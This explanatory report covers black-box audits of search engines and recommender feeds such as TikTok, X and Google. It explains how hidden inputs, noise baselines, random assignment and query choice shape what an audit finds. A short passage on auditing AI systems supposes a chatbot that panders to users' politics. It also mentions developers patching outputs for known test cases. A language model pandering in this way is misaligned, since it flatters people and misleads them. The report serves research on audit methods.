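# Black-box audits of recommender and search systems, and the problem of undisclosed inputs

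## What a black-box audit is and what counts as an input

A black-box audit is a study of a software system through its inputs and outputs alone, without access to its code, model or data. The auditor chooses the inputs, records the outputs and infers how the system behaves. This report covers black-box audits of search engines and of recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks the items a user sees on services such as YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and X. Independent auditors typically have no access beyond inputs and outputs, according to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026).

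Personalisation makes auditing harder. It covers any difference in output that depends on who the user is, or is taken to be, and on what the user has done. Someone testing a spam filter can run the same thousand emails through it and count the mistakes. A personalised feed has no such fixed test set, because it responds to the user's attributes and to a history that grows with every test. The auditor therefore has to choose an input configuration, which is the full set of values for an account or query, such as location, declared age, watch history and search words.

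Nobody outside the company has the full list of those values. An undisclosed input is a variable that affects the output when the operator has not told outsiders that it uses the variable, or how. Most of the difficulties with these audits arise because an auditor cannot deliberately set, hold fixed or vary an input they don't know about.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

The method descends from field tests of discrimination. US civic groups and researchers ran early versions in the 1940s and 1950s, and in the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person audits of the housing market (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, 2021). In a paired test, two people of different races, matched on traits such as age and appearance, ask about the same home, and the researchers compare how the landlord or agent treats them.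 Later researchers sent written applications instead of people. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending each employer four résumés that varied systematically, and found that employers called Black applicants back less often than white ones with equal qualifications.

Audits that use human testers and audits that use résumés both have a weakness that algorithm audits inherited. Two testers always differ in ways the researcher cannot see. Using résumés that differ only in the name avoids that problem, but the name may signal more than race.

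In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the audit method to internet platforms. They noted a large difference from housing audits, which estimate how common discrimination is among many landlords, none of whom matters individually. An algorithm audit usually targets one company, which can be expected to resist. They described five audit designs.

- In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. This is the only one of the five that is not a black-box method.
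- In a noninvasive user audit, ordinary users report or share what a platform showed them. The modern form is data donation, in which real users give researchers a record of what they were shown or did, often through a browser extension.
- A scraping audit sends queries automatically without imitating a user. Journalists at *The Atlantic* requested Netflix web addresses one after another in this way and counted 76,897 micro-genres.
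- A sock puppet audit uses accounts or browser profiles that researchers run to imitate users.
- A crowdsourced audit replaces the puppets with people, paid or volunteer, who carry out the researchers' instructions.

At the time, Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing, largely because they feared that automated accounts would break US computer-misuse law. Sock puppets give auditors more control than real users do, but are less realistic. A sock puppet has only the history its makers gave it and is at best a proxy for a real person. Real users have their own devices and naturally accumulated profiles and browsing histories, but *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) points out that their circumstances differ in ways that are hard to control for.

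### The five steps, with an example

*Why do we need to be bots?* (Krafft, Hauer and Zweig) divides a black-box analysis into five steps: sending inputs, collecting outputs, cleaning the data, analysing it and presenting the result. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates each step by examining whether TikTok tailors advertising to minors. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets transparency, risk and audit duties for large online platforms, forbids showing minors ads based on profiling.

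They first created pairs of sock puppets, each with one account aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender, German location and assigned interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). On the first day, each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos, stopping once it had watched 25 of them or considered 51 candidates. Then, for ten days in December 2025, both accounts in a pair scrolled the main feed for an hour a day at the same time. Their behavioural policy, the rule that determines what a sock puppet watches, likes, follows or skips, used a language model to read each video's title and description. If the topic matched, the account watched, liked and bookmarked the video; otherwise it skipped the video.

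The software collected descriptions, hashtags and images for every video in the feed, including the skipped ones. The skipped videos matter because the output under study is what TikTok offered, and a list of only the watched videos would mostly reflect the puppet's rule for choosing what to watch.

Cleaning the data took more judgement. A second model sorted the videos into formal ads (which TikTok is paid to show), commercial posts that creators had labelled as such, commercial posts without a label, and everything else. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand, and the model's category matched theirs about nine times in ten. The team dropped the pair of politics accounts because their feeds had drifted into AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which neither the model nor the humans could label reliably. That left six accounts and 7,095 videos, 1,346 of them with advertising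 of some kind.

The estimated profiling effect is the share of an account's ads that matched its interest, minus the share of ads on that topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. The 16-year-old "beauty" account received 148 commercial posts from creators and brands, and 136 of them (91.9%) were about beauty. For the other two minors, the figure was 5 of 89 (5.6%), so the estimated effect is 86.3 percentage points. The significance test treats each ad as a separate draw, which is generous because all of an account's ads come from one evolving history. But a gap this large would survive a much stricter test.

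Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok does not profile minors for formal ads but strongly tailors creators' commercial posts, which fall outside the law's definition of an advertisement. The second finding is well supported. The first rests on 28 formal ads across three accounts. The gaming account got formal ads that matched its interest more often than the other two did (three of seven, against two of 21). Solarova and colleagues reasonably set this difference aside because the numbers are so small, but the small numbers also weaken the finding of compliance.

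### Five kinds of input

The TikTok researchers set age, gender, interest, location and a rule of behaviour. A personalised system can use many other inputs, and the auditor has more control over some than others.

| Kind of input | Examples | What an auditor running sock puppets can do |
|---|---|---|
| What the user declares | Birth date, gender, interests picked at sign-up | Set it |
| What the user does | Searches, viewing time, likes, skips, follows | Set the rule, but not the history that results |
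| What the device and network reveal | Internet address, time zone, browser, language | Set the known ones, with effort |
| What the platform infers | Interests, likely age, resemblance to other users | Not see it |
| The state of the platform | Time, stock of content, running experiments | Observe the time and sample the content; not see the experiments |

Declared inputs are easy to enter, but the auditor cannot tell how much weight the platform gives them. In the TikTok study, the only signal of age was the birth date entered at registration. If TikTok also estimates age from behaviour, it might treat a 16-year-old and a 21-year-old who act identically as closer in age than their birth dates suggest.

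An account's behaviour is hard to hold fixed because it depends on what the platform shows. Both fitness accounts followed the same policy for the same ten hours, but the adult's feed had much shorter videos, so that account got through 2,341 videos and the minor's got through 876. After the first session, the accounts had different histories, so any later difference between them mixes the effect of age with the effect of what each had already watched. Carry-over, the effect of an earlier query or action on a later output, also occurs within a single account. The YouTube audit *Empire Amplifier* (2026) dealt with it by using each sock puppet only once.

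The researchers ran that audit's Kyrgyzstan puppets on machines physically in the country, with the browser set to Kyrgyz. Most auditors instead rent an internet address in the intended location, which can fail. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) matched language, time zone and network address to the United States, but TikTok still banned one account after the first day because its rented address appeared to be outside the country. The ban made that mismatch visible, but auditors would not see one that only shifted the recommendations.

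An auditor cannot observe a system's inferences. TikTok says it scores each video by estimating how likely the user is to interact with it, and that the estimate also takes into account how other users behave. So a puppet's feed depends partly on what other users do and on which of them the system treats as similar to the puppet. The auditor can only guess at these inputs from the feed.

The platform itself also changes while the audit runs. Google tells its users that time may be one of the biggest reasons two people see different search results, since new pages enter the index constantly and searches a few minutes apart can differ. Results can also depend on which data centre answers the query. Companies also run A/B tests, experiments that show altered results to some users to see how they react, and an auditor cannot tell which accounts are in one.

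With data donation, the researcher can no longer set the first three kinds of input and can at best observe what donors agree to share of them.

Companies publish some of their inputs, but the lists are open-ended. TikTok (2023) introduces its list with "including things like", then names user interactions, video information, and device and account settings. Naming an input also doesn't reveal how much it counts. According to The Independent's *TikTok explains how its algorithm really works*, TikTok gives device and language settings "lower weight" than other factors. An auditor would want to know how much lower before paying for fifty phones instead of using fifty browser windows.

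### Control accounts and the noise baseline

To test one input, auditors compare a treatment account with a control account that matches it in everything the auditor sets except that input. For example, the treatment account might be "male" and the control "female". If their results differ, the cause might be gender, but it might also be an A/B test or a freshly updated index.

The standard remedy is to run one of the accounts twice. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) tested gender with four accounts: one male, one female, one "other" and a second female account configured exactly like the first. The two female accounts should receive identical results, so the amount they differ is the noise baseline. In an invented example, the two female accounts disagree on one search result in ten, and the male account disagrees with them on three in ten.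 About two results in ten could then be due to gender. If the male account also disagreed on only one in ten, there would be no sign of a gender effect.

Adding one duplicate account to each experiment protects against inputs the auditor doesn't know about, as long as they affect accounts at random. (The next section covers what happens when they don't.) But one duplicate gives only a rough estimate of the noise, which can be large. Krafft and colleagues found that Facebook accounts they had set up the same way soon saw different posts.

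The TikTok study had no duplicate accounts, which makes some of its results hard to interpret. In the fitness pair, the adult received 301 formal ads and the minor received none, as expected. In the beauty pair, the minor received 21 and the adult 6. TikTok's advertisers may treat beauty differently, or one of the two accounts may have been unusual. A second 21-year-old account with the same interest would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

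### Why operators keep inputs undisclosed

Platforms protect their ranking systems as trade secrets. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the exact formula, which a competitor could copy, but a weaker one for withholding the names of the variables, many of which TikTok and Google already publish.

Resistance to manipulation seems to me the stronger reason for keeping inputs secret. YouTube once let uploaders mark a video as a "response" to another, which presumably made YouTube more likely to recommend it to people who had just watched the original. In 2012, as Sandvig and colleagues describe, some uploaders worked this out, and knowing that one input was enough for them to collect advertising revenue by attaching videos with suggestive preview images to popular clips on current topics. Reddit published most of its ranking code on principle but withheld the part that protects its vote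 counts from automated accounts. The argument is weaker for inputs that a spammer cannot usefully fake, such as the viewer's own location or watch history, and those are often the ones an auditor most needs to know about.

Secrecy can also hide self-dealing. American Airlines ran SABRE, a system travel agents used to book flights on many airlines, and its staff chose display criteria that pushed American's own flights to the top. In 1984 US regulators ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. SABRE was far simpler than a modern feed, so the precedent shows only that compulsory disclosure is possible in principle. A section below covers the EU's current attempt.

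The last reason is complexity, which can leave an input undisclosed even when nobody is withholding it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) notes that individual engineers at large companies rarely understand how all parts of the platform operate. Publishing the code does not settle the matter either. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what a part of Reddit's published code did, and some of them ended up feeding data into it to see what came out.

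## How undisclosed inputs distort an audit's findings

A simple equation helps to explain how undisclosed inputs cause errors:

Y = f(X, U, e)

The output that an auditor records, such as the share of political posts in a feed, can be written as Y = f(X, U, e). Here f is the system, X is everything the auditor sets, U is every input that the auditor doesn't know the system uses, and e is randomness. In the TikTok study of advertising to minors, X included declared age, location and the behavioural policy. U might have included an age estimate based on viewing habits.

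The auditor wants to know the effect of changing one part of X from x₀ to x₁. For a single account, that effect is f(x₁, U, e) − f(x₀, U, e). Nobody can observe it directly, because an account can't have a declared age of both 16 and 21 at once. The effect may also depend on U, so the same change can affect two accounts differently.

In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ask auditors to specify in advance the intervention, the outcome, and the metric that turns the outcome into a number. Their model of a recommender contains two variables that an outside auditor cannot fully see: the user's true preferences and the history of every other user. In *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with an Instagram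 feed full of dog videos, which may reflect a narrow algorithm or a user who ignores everything except dogs. They propose rerunning the recommender with different training data or user information, but on a live platform an outsider can try changing only the user information.

Black-box tests are also limited in what they can prove. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) studied auditors who control only some inputs and cannot reset the system. If such an auditor changes X and sees Y change, they could still be wrong to conclude that X matters, because another possible system would have produced the same outputs whatever they did. Nor can they conclude that X doesn't matter if the system ignores every change they try, since it might respond to one they didn't try. Auditors therefore have to rely on statistical evidence.

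### Five ways to go wrong

Sometimes every puppet has the same value of U. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) describes AdFisher, a tool that runs simulated users in fresh browsers and compares the ads Google serves them. The researchers ran all the browsers on one machine so that location, network address and operating system could not differ. But Google might notice many browsers at one address and stop varying its ads, and the experiment would then miss a real effect. Similarly, every account in the AI-agent audit of X was new. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* warns that X may weigh profile details differently for established users, so a result that is correct for the puppets can be wrong for almost all other users.

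A different error arises when U changes along with X, because the auditor then attributes U's effect to X. Latanya Sweeney searched for people's names over about a month and found that characteristically Black names brought up more ads containing the word "arrest" than characteristically white names. Tschantz and colleagues point out that Sweeney did not describe how she assigned the two kinds of name to searches. If she had searched for most of the Black names early in the month, a change in the ads over time would have looked like an effect of race. Tschantz and colleagues had no reason to think this had happened, but Sweeney's description of the design does not rule it out.

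U can also vary among puppets independently of X, which adds the kind of noise that duplicate accounts measure. Tschantz and colleagues started two browsers at the same time and had each reload a *Chicago Tribune* page 200 times at one-minute intervals. Each browser got certain kinds of ads for a while and then other kinds, perhaps because Google moves users between pools of ads.

In other cases the platform never registers the input being tested. The accounts in the X audit did not declare a gender, so the researchers signalled it through the display name and hoped that X would infer it. On average, gender had no significant effect on any outcome. By itself, that result cannot show whether X ignored gender or failed to infer it from the names. The same false "no effect" occurs when a platform fails to record a puppet's likes or views, as the section on TikTok discusses.

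Finally, the auditor may find a real effect but attribute it to the wrong cause. In one AdFisher experiment, some browsers visited websites about substance abuse while the others waited, then all of them collected ads on a news site. Only the browsers that had visited those websites received ads for a clinic called Watershed Rehab. The visits clearly changed the ads, but it is less clear that they did so because Google inferred an interest in substance abuse. The pages also covered other topics, and an advertiser might have been targeting visitors to one particular site. Google's Ad Settings page was meant to show users what Google had inferred about them. Datta and colleagues found no difference between the two groups on that page, so Google was using information about the visits that the page did not show.

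### An example with suspected bots

Suppose a platform secretly flags accounts it suspects of being bots. Political posts make up 20% of an ordinary account's feed if the user's declared age is 20, and 30% if it is 50. For flagged accounts, the share is 20% at either age. Raising the declared age from 20 to 50 therefore increases the share by 10 percentage points for ordinary accounts and by 0 for flagged ones. If the platform flags 5% of its real users, the true average effect among real users is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5 points.

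Now suppose the platform flags all of the auditor's sock puppets. The auditor finds that 20% of posts are political at both ages and reports that age has no effect.

Control accounts don't reveal this error. Two puppets with a declared age of 50 both get 20%, so the noise baseline is zero and the result looks unusually clean. With identical accounts, the auditor is comparing f(x, u, e) with f(x, u, e′). The undisclosed input u is the same on both sides, so only randomness can make the results differ, and adding more puppets makes the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

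Duplicates do help when the flag varies between puppets:

| Puppets the platform flags | Effect the auditor measures | Pairs of 50-year-old duplicates that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | None |
| Half, at random | 5 points | About half |
| All | 0 points | None |

Even in the middle row, duplicate accounts for a 20-year-old would always get the same results, because the flag makes no difference at that age. An auditor who duplicated only the younger account would miss the problem.

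Outside auditors cannot easily establish whether platforms do this. Tschantz and colleagues raise the possibility that Google treats suspected automated users differently to make its system harder to reverse-engineer. Datta and colleagues reply, in effect, that it would be odd for Google to behave questionably only towards people looking for questionable behaviour. Their reply offers some reassurance against false alarms, but an audit could still miss effects, since a platform that shows suspected bots a blander feed would produce the false zero described above.

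Researchers can try to make their puppets less conspicuous. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* tested different settings against several existing bot detectors before running its audit. This is sensible, but passing those detectors doesn't guarantee passing TikTok's. Deliberately varying the puppets would be more informative, for example by running some on real phones or on accounts several years old. If the effect of the user's age differed between these groups, the auditor would know that an undisclosed input was affecting the results. This works only if the auditor guesses which differences matter.

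### Too many configurations to try

Auditors usually can't test every combination of inputs. Twenty inputs with only two possible values each produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and each additional two-valued input doubles that number. The X audit, which was large for the field, ran 1,120 accounts, or about one for every 936 combinations.

Factorial designs, which vary many inputs at once, can greatly reduce the number of accounts an audit needs if the inputs don't interact, meaning that each one shifts the output by the same amount whatever the others are. With 20 inputs, the audit then has only 21 unknowns to estimate: a starting level and 20 effects. A standard design estimates them all with 24 accounts. Each input is on in 12 accounts and off in the other 12, and no two inputs are correlated across the accounts. Changing one input at a time, with 12 accounts for each change and 12 shared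 controls, would take 252 accounts to make comparisons of the same size.

Most of the saving disappears when inputs interact. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, so allowing for pairwise interactions raises the number of unknowns to 211, and allowing for every possible interaction brings it back to 1,048,576. The bot example is an interaction, because age matters only when the flag is off. There is some evidence that real systems behave like this. In the X audit, changing age, gender or location had little effect on average, but it affected particular personas in opposite directions. A factorial design is also limited to inputs the auditor has thought of.

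### What random assignment rescues

The strongest reply to the problems above is to assign X at random, as experimental scientists have long done to deal with hidden variables. If a coin toss decides which puppets are 20 and which are 50, the choice cannot depend on U. On average, both groups contain the same mix of hidden values, so the difference between their average results is an unbiased estimate of the average effect of X among those puppets. The auditor doesn't need to know what U contains, or even that it exists.

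A permutation test, which Tschantz and colleagues recommend, then measures how easily chance could explain the result. Suppose an auditor randomly splits eight browsers into two groups of four. If X had no effect, each browser would have produced the same output in either group, so the auditor can recalculate the gap for each of the 70 possible splits. If no other split gives a gap as large as the observed one, the p-value is 1/70, or about 1.4%.

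A permutation test can show that the input the auditor varied had some effect even when the browsers aren't independent, and they often aren't. In one experiment by Tschantz and colleagues, browsers running alone received 37 different ads, while comparable browsers running beside seven others received 25. The pattern recurred in three repetitions. An estimate of the average effect is harder to interpret under these conditions, because each browser's output also depends on what the auditor did with the others.

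Random assignment therefore prevents U from changing systematically with X, and it turns the remaining variation into noise that the auditor can measure. This works only if the auditor introduces no other difference afterwards. In a drug trial on mice, handling the treated mice more than the others would spoil the comparison. In the bot example, even a perfectly randomised audit yields an average of zero, which is correct for the flagged puppets, but they are nothing like the other 95% of users. Randomisation also does not reveal whether the platform registered X, or which inferred trait produced an effect.

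Economists met a related problem in résumé studies of hiring, where researchers can randomise the names. In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, Neumark addresses a 1993 critique by Heckman and Siegelman. Suppose an employer applies no penalty for race and interviews anyone whose visible qualifications plus unseen ability seem likely to exceed a threshold. The employer believes that unseen ability has the same average among Black and white applicants but varies twice as much among white applicants.

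With invented numbers, the formula in Neumark gives opposite findings depending on the quality of résumé that the researchers hold fixed. If the résumés fall short of the employer's standard for an interview by one standard deviation of Black applicants' unseen ability, about 31% of white applicants and 16% of Black applicants get an interview, because more of the white applicants have exceptional unseen ability. If the résumés exceed the standard by the same amount, the figures are 69% and 84%, and the employer appears to discriminate against white applicants instead.

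Neumark's solution is to vary the quality of the résumés within the study and use the extra information to separate discrimination from the difference in spread. This assumes that qualifications affect perceived productivity equally for both groups. In platform audits, too, the value at which an auditor fixes an input can affect the findings. If every puppet has the same short watch history, the effect of gender or age may differ from the effect with a different history.

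### Influence through proxies

Controlling behaviour can also hide the effect the auditor is looking for. If "male" and "female" puppets watch exactly the same videos, the audit tests only the direct effect of the declared gender. Real men and women watch different videos on average, so a platform could treat them very differently based on viewing history, without using the gender field.

*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to measure an input's indirect influence on a model's decisions. Its standard example is redlining, in which lenders excluded race from their decisions but used the postcode, which in a segregated city is a close proxy for race. An auditor who scrambles the race column in a lender's data will see no change in the decisions. Scrambling the postcode as well removes the proxy, but also any legitimate information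 the postcode carries.

Their method instead changes the other columns just enough that they no longer predict race. For a numerical column such as income, it replaces the separate distributions for each racial group with a single distribution that lies between them. Someone at the 80th percentile of their group gets the same altered income whichever group they belong to. The auditor then runs the unchanged model on the altered data, and the fall in accuracy measures the indirect influence of race.

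Adler and colleagues tested their new method on artificial data with three columns containing the same information: A, B, which was twice A, and C, which was minus A. A decision tree trained on the data used only A. An earlier method based on scrambling correctly showed that the tree didn't use B or C. With the new method, removing either B or C cut accuracy from 100% to 53%, close to guessing, because removing the information in either column also removes it from A.

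The two methods measure different things. Changing B alone would never change the tree's output, so B is not a cause of the decision in the ordinary sense. But if B were race and A were the postcode, most people would still want to know about the connection. An audit that changes only the declared gender resembles the scrambling method, so a finding of "no effect" should be taken to mean only that changing the declared gender by itself had no effect.

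Adler and colleagues' method needs a dataset whose columns the auditor can read and rewrite, and a model that accepts the altered rows. An auditor of TikTok or X has neither. The undisclosed inputs, U, are exactly the missing columns, and the platform could recover gender from any of them.

### Three kinds of claim

The damage undisclosed inputs do depends on what the auditor wants to claim. An auditor can show that something can happen while knowing almost nothing about these inputs. In another AdFisher experiment, Datta and colleagues randomly set the gender of simulated users on Google's Ad Settings page and had them visit job sites. In May, the "men" received more ads from a career-coaching agency that promised large salaries, and the difference was statistically significant. Repetitions in July were inconclusive. The May result is still good evidence that gender affected those ads at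 that time. The July results don't show that the effect had gone, since the advertisers may have changed or the experiment may have missed it. For the same reason, an audit of this kind can detect a breach of a rule against unequal treatment, but failing to find one doesn't prove compliance.

Claims about how often something happens to real users require more information. In the bot example, the auditor would have to know that 5% of users are flagged and how the effect differs between flagged and ordinary accounts. Puppets don't show which values of U real users have, or in what proportions. Datta and colleagues say that generalising to all users would require a random sample of users, network addresses, browsers and behaviours, which they consider prohibitively expensive.

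One way around this is to experiment on real people, who bring their own values of U. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. The researchers did not need a list of X's inputs to find this, but their treatment was the entire algorithm, so the comparison cannot show which input was responsible.

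Auditors need to know the most about undisclosed inputs when they try to explain why something happens, because the explanation usually involves those inputs. Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google had chosen to show the coaching ads to men or the agency had bid more for male viewers, because they could not observe Google's decisions separately from those of its advertisers.

### Would more access help?

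Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make a similar general argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, mostly about language models and other neural networks. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors guess which ones are relevant, and their choice biases the findings. Auditors also cannot examine components separately, for instance to learn whether a filter or the underlying model blocked something. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the output for those cases without fixing the flaw. Black-box explanations of individual decisions often fail to identify the real cause, and finding a fault from outside gives little guidance on how to repair it.

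"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" proposes two further kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor inspect and modify the model's internals. For example, if an auditor tests whether a chatbot panders to users' politics and finds no examples in many conversations, it might still pander in others. It would be much stronger evidence against pandering if the model's internal states contained no trace of whether the user was conservative or liberal. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, source code, training data and deployment details.

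The second kind seems more useful for the problem of undisclosed inputs. A list of the variables a platform uses would move many of them from U to X, and a record of which puppets it had flagged would resolve the bot example. White-box access to a ranking model might not resolve that example if a separate system did the flagging.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that any informative audit needs. Such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system under study and works regardless of the system's internals. This position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who object to relying on black-box access alone. The paper also claims that AI systems are easy to query repeatedly and that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Neither claim applies well to personalised feeds, where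 each query changes the account's history and the platform may treat a test account differently from a real one.

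## Google and Bing search: queries, control accounts and background noise

Many audits of search engines test whether personalisation shows people only what fits their existing views, a fear that the activist Eli Pariser made famous in the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Two of Pariser's friends had searched Google for "BP" during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and got very different results. But results also differ for reasons other than personalisation, and much of the work in a search audit goes into ruling those out.

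Search is easier to audit than a feed, because an auditor can send the same query from many accounts at the same moment. Hannák and colleagues did this with Google in autumn 2012 and published the results in 2013. An extended version of the paper, published in 2017, added Bing and DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users.

### Keeping everything else the same

Hannák and colleagues used 120 queries, ten in each of 12 categories. Most came from Google Zeitgeist, Google's yearly list of popular searches, and ten came from the popular health topics on WebMD. They wanted variety, because they didn't know which queries Google personalised, and they wanted queries that many people type. They avoided searches for a particular website, which have a single right answer and leave little to personalise.

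The researchers ran each query from every account at the same time, so changes to the search index affected all accounts equally. They sent all the queries to one server address, which kept them in the same data centre. Unless they were testing location, they also sent the queries from neighbouring IP addresses so that the search engine would place every account in the same area. They used the ordinary search page because search engines' APIs sometimes return different results.

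A Google search could affect the results of the next one, an effect called carry-over. When Hannák and colleagues searched for "hawaii" and then immediately for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, Google returned a page about the chain in Hawaii, although their browser was in Boston. To measure how long carry-over lasts, they had one browser search for "test" and then "touring", while another searched only for "touring". When the first browser's searches were less than ten minutes apart, the two browsers shared only about seven in ten links for "touring", and the first browser got pages about the Turing test. After ten minutes the difference disappeared. The researchers therefore waited 11 minutes between queries, so a list of 120 took about 22 hours. They saw no carry-over on Bing or DuckDuckGo but kept the same wait there.

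Each experiment also included a duplicate account to measure the noise baseline.

### Comparing two lists of results

An auditor also has to decide what counts as a difference. Suppose one account gets the results A, B, C, D and another gets A, C, B, E.

| Measure | Calculation for this example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index: the share of all results that appear in both lists | 3 shared results out of 5 different ones | 0.6 |
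| Edit distance: the changes needed to turn one list into the other | Swap B and C, replace D with E | 2 |
| Kendall's tau: agreement in order, here for shared results only | 2 pairs in the same order minus 1 reversed pair, divided by 3 pairs | 0.33 |
| Difference by rank: the share of positions with different results | Positions 2, 3 and 4 out of 4 | 75% |

The Jaccard index ignores order, so it equals 1 for two lists with the same links in opposite orders. Comparing results rank by rank can exaggerate a small change. If Google inserts one new link at the top of a page of ten and drops the last one, all ten positions change, although the two pages still share nine links. The Jaccard index is then 9/11, or 0.82, and the edit distance is 2. If an auditor reports only one of these measures, the same two pages can look nearly identical or completely different.

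### What 300 real users saw

To measure personalisation among real people, Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person received two dollars to let a web page run 80 searches in their logged-in browser. The searches passed through the researchers' server, which simultaneously sent each query from two nearly empty accounts.

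The researchers compared the pages rank by rank. Results sometimes differed between the two empty accounts, and they differed more often between the real users and the empty accounts. Averaged over all ranks, the gap between these two rates was 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. The researchers report these figures as the share of results that differed due to personalisation.

Results near the top of the page varied least. On Google, the most personalised queries included the shop names "gap", "hollister" and "home depot", as well as "greece" and "human rights", while "what is gout" was among the least personalised. On Bing, "tax cuts" and "abortion" were among the most personalised queries, and "gap" and "hollister" were among the least.

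Hannák and colleagues call these figures a lower bound. Google refused encrypted searches sent through another server, so the real users' searches were unencrypted, and Google switches off some personalisation for unencrypted searches. However, the empty accounts used encrypted search, and that mismatch could have pushed the Google figure up. In a pilot with browsers that had no history, results from two encrypted browsers had an average Jaccard index of 0.998, compared with 0.95 for an encrypted and an unencrypted browser. For pages of ten results, 0.95 means roughly one replaced link on every fourth page. Part of the 11.7% may therefore reflect encryption, which doesn't affect Bing's figure.

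Google showed the real users branches of shops in different places, even though all their searches reached it from the same internet address. It must have had another source of information about where they were, perhaps their accounts' past activity. The researchers could only infer this undisclosed input from its effect on the results.

### What mattered for synthetic accounts

Nobody outside Google knew the full history of the real accounts, so Hannák and colleagues created new ones and varied one input at a time. In the extended study, they ran all 120 queries from each account daily for 30 days.

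| Input | What the researchers varied | Effect beyond noise |
|---|---|---|
| Login and cookies | Logged in, logged out, or cookies cleared after each search | Google: order of results. Bing: order and content |
| Location | Internet addresses in ten US states | Yes, on both |
| Browser and operating system | Five browsers, four operating systems | None |
| Declared profile | Gender, age from 15 to 65, and postcode on Bing | None |
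| Search history | 100 extra searches a day typical of one demographic group, with or without clicks | None |
| Browsing history (Google only) | Daily visits to 50 websites popular with one group | None |
| Loyalty to a news site | 24 news searches a day, always clicking the same site | None |

DuckDuckGo's results were essentially the same wherever the search came from, as the company promises.

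The location effect was modest. The average Jaccard index between states was 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing. Hannák and colleagues describe this as about one different result per page, but for two lists of ten results, an index of 0.91 is closer to one replaced link on every second page. The 2013 version of the paper gives an average edit distance of 2.12 on Google. The 2017 version labels the same number Kendall's tau, which must be a mistake because Kendall's tau cannot exceed 1.

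An audit can be distorted if Google gets a machine's location wrong. Nine of the 22 machines that the researchers rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia received links to British websites. Google had apparently placed these nine in the UK, probably because of an error in a database that matches internet addresses to places. The researchers noticed because the other 13 machines got American results. If they had rented only the nine, Google would have placed every account in the wrong country, and the duplicate accounts would not have exposed the error because their results would still have matched.

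### Why so many inputs showed no effect

The simplest explanation is that Google and Bing didn't use these inputs. For gender and age, this fits Google's later statement that it doesn't personalise search results by demographic profile. The explanation is less convincing for search history, because Google had written in 2011 that it did use a person's past queries. Hannák and colleagues were surprised by the result and suggested that history might matter only for a few minutes, as carry-over. If so, their 11-minute wait removed the effect the history experiment was meant to detect.

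The invented histories may also have been too weak. Each account made 100 searches a day typical of its group, and then the same 120 test searches as every other account, so more than half of its history was shared. The researchers worried that the search engine might not detect a clear pattern in such a varied history, so they added the accounts that always clicked on one news site. Even a month of this much simpler pattern didn't move the favoured site up the page.

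Averaging over the query list could hide an effect limited to a few queries. If declaring a different gender replaced one link in the results for each of three queries and left the other 117 unchanged, the average Jaccard index would fall from 1 to about 0.995, a drop too small to notice on a graph.

The experiment also left some inputs unset. The new accounts had no long history of email and no friends on Google+, the social network whose connections Google said it used at the time. Hannák and colleagues say their method can identify personalisation but cannot show its absence, because they tested a limited number of inputs and search terms.

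### How the choice of queries shapes the answer

In *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues tested one input, location, on three types of query: 33 local terms such as "school" and "KFC", 87 controversial topics and the names of 120 politicians. They sent each query to Google's mobile site from 59 places: 22 US states, 22 counties in Ohio and 15 voting districts in one of those counties.

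The researchers simulated searches from different places by replacing the GPS coordinates that a phone would normally supply. To check that this worked, they sent identical coordinates from 50 machines around the country. The machines received 94% identical results, so Google was relying mostly on the coordinates rather than IP addresses. The researchers also ran each query twice at the same time from each simulated location to measure noise.

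For local terms such as "school" and "hospital", between 18% and 34% of results changed with location after subtracting noise, and the differences grew with distance. For politicians and controversial topics, the changes barely exceeded the noise. Whether an auditor concludes that location matters therefore depends on which queries they test.

An average over a mixed list of queries depends on the proportion of each type. If location changed 30% of results for local terms and none for the rest, the average over these 240 queries would be about 4%. If half the queries were local, the average would be 15%, with no difference in Google's behavior.

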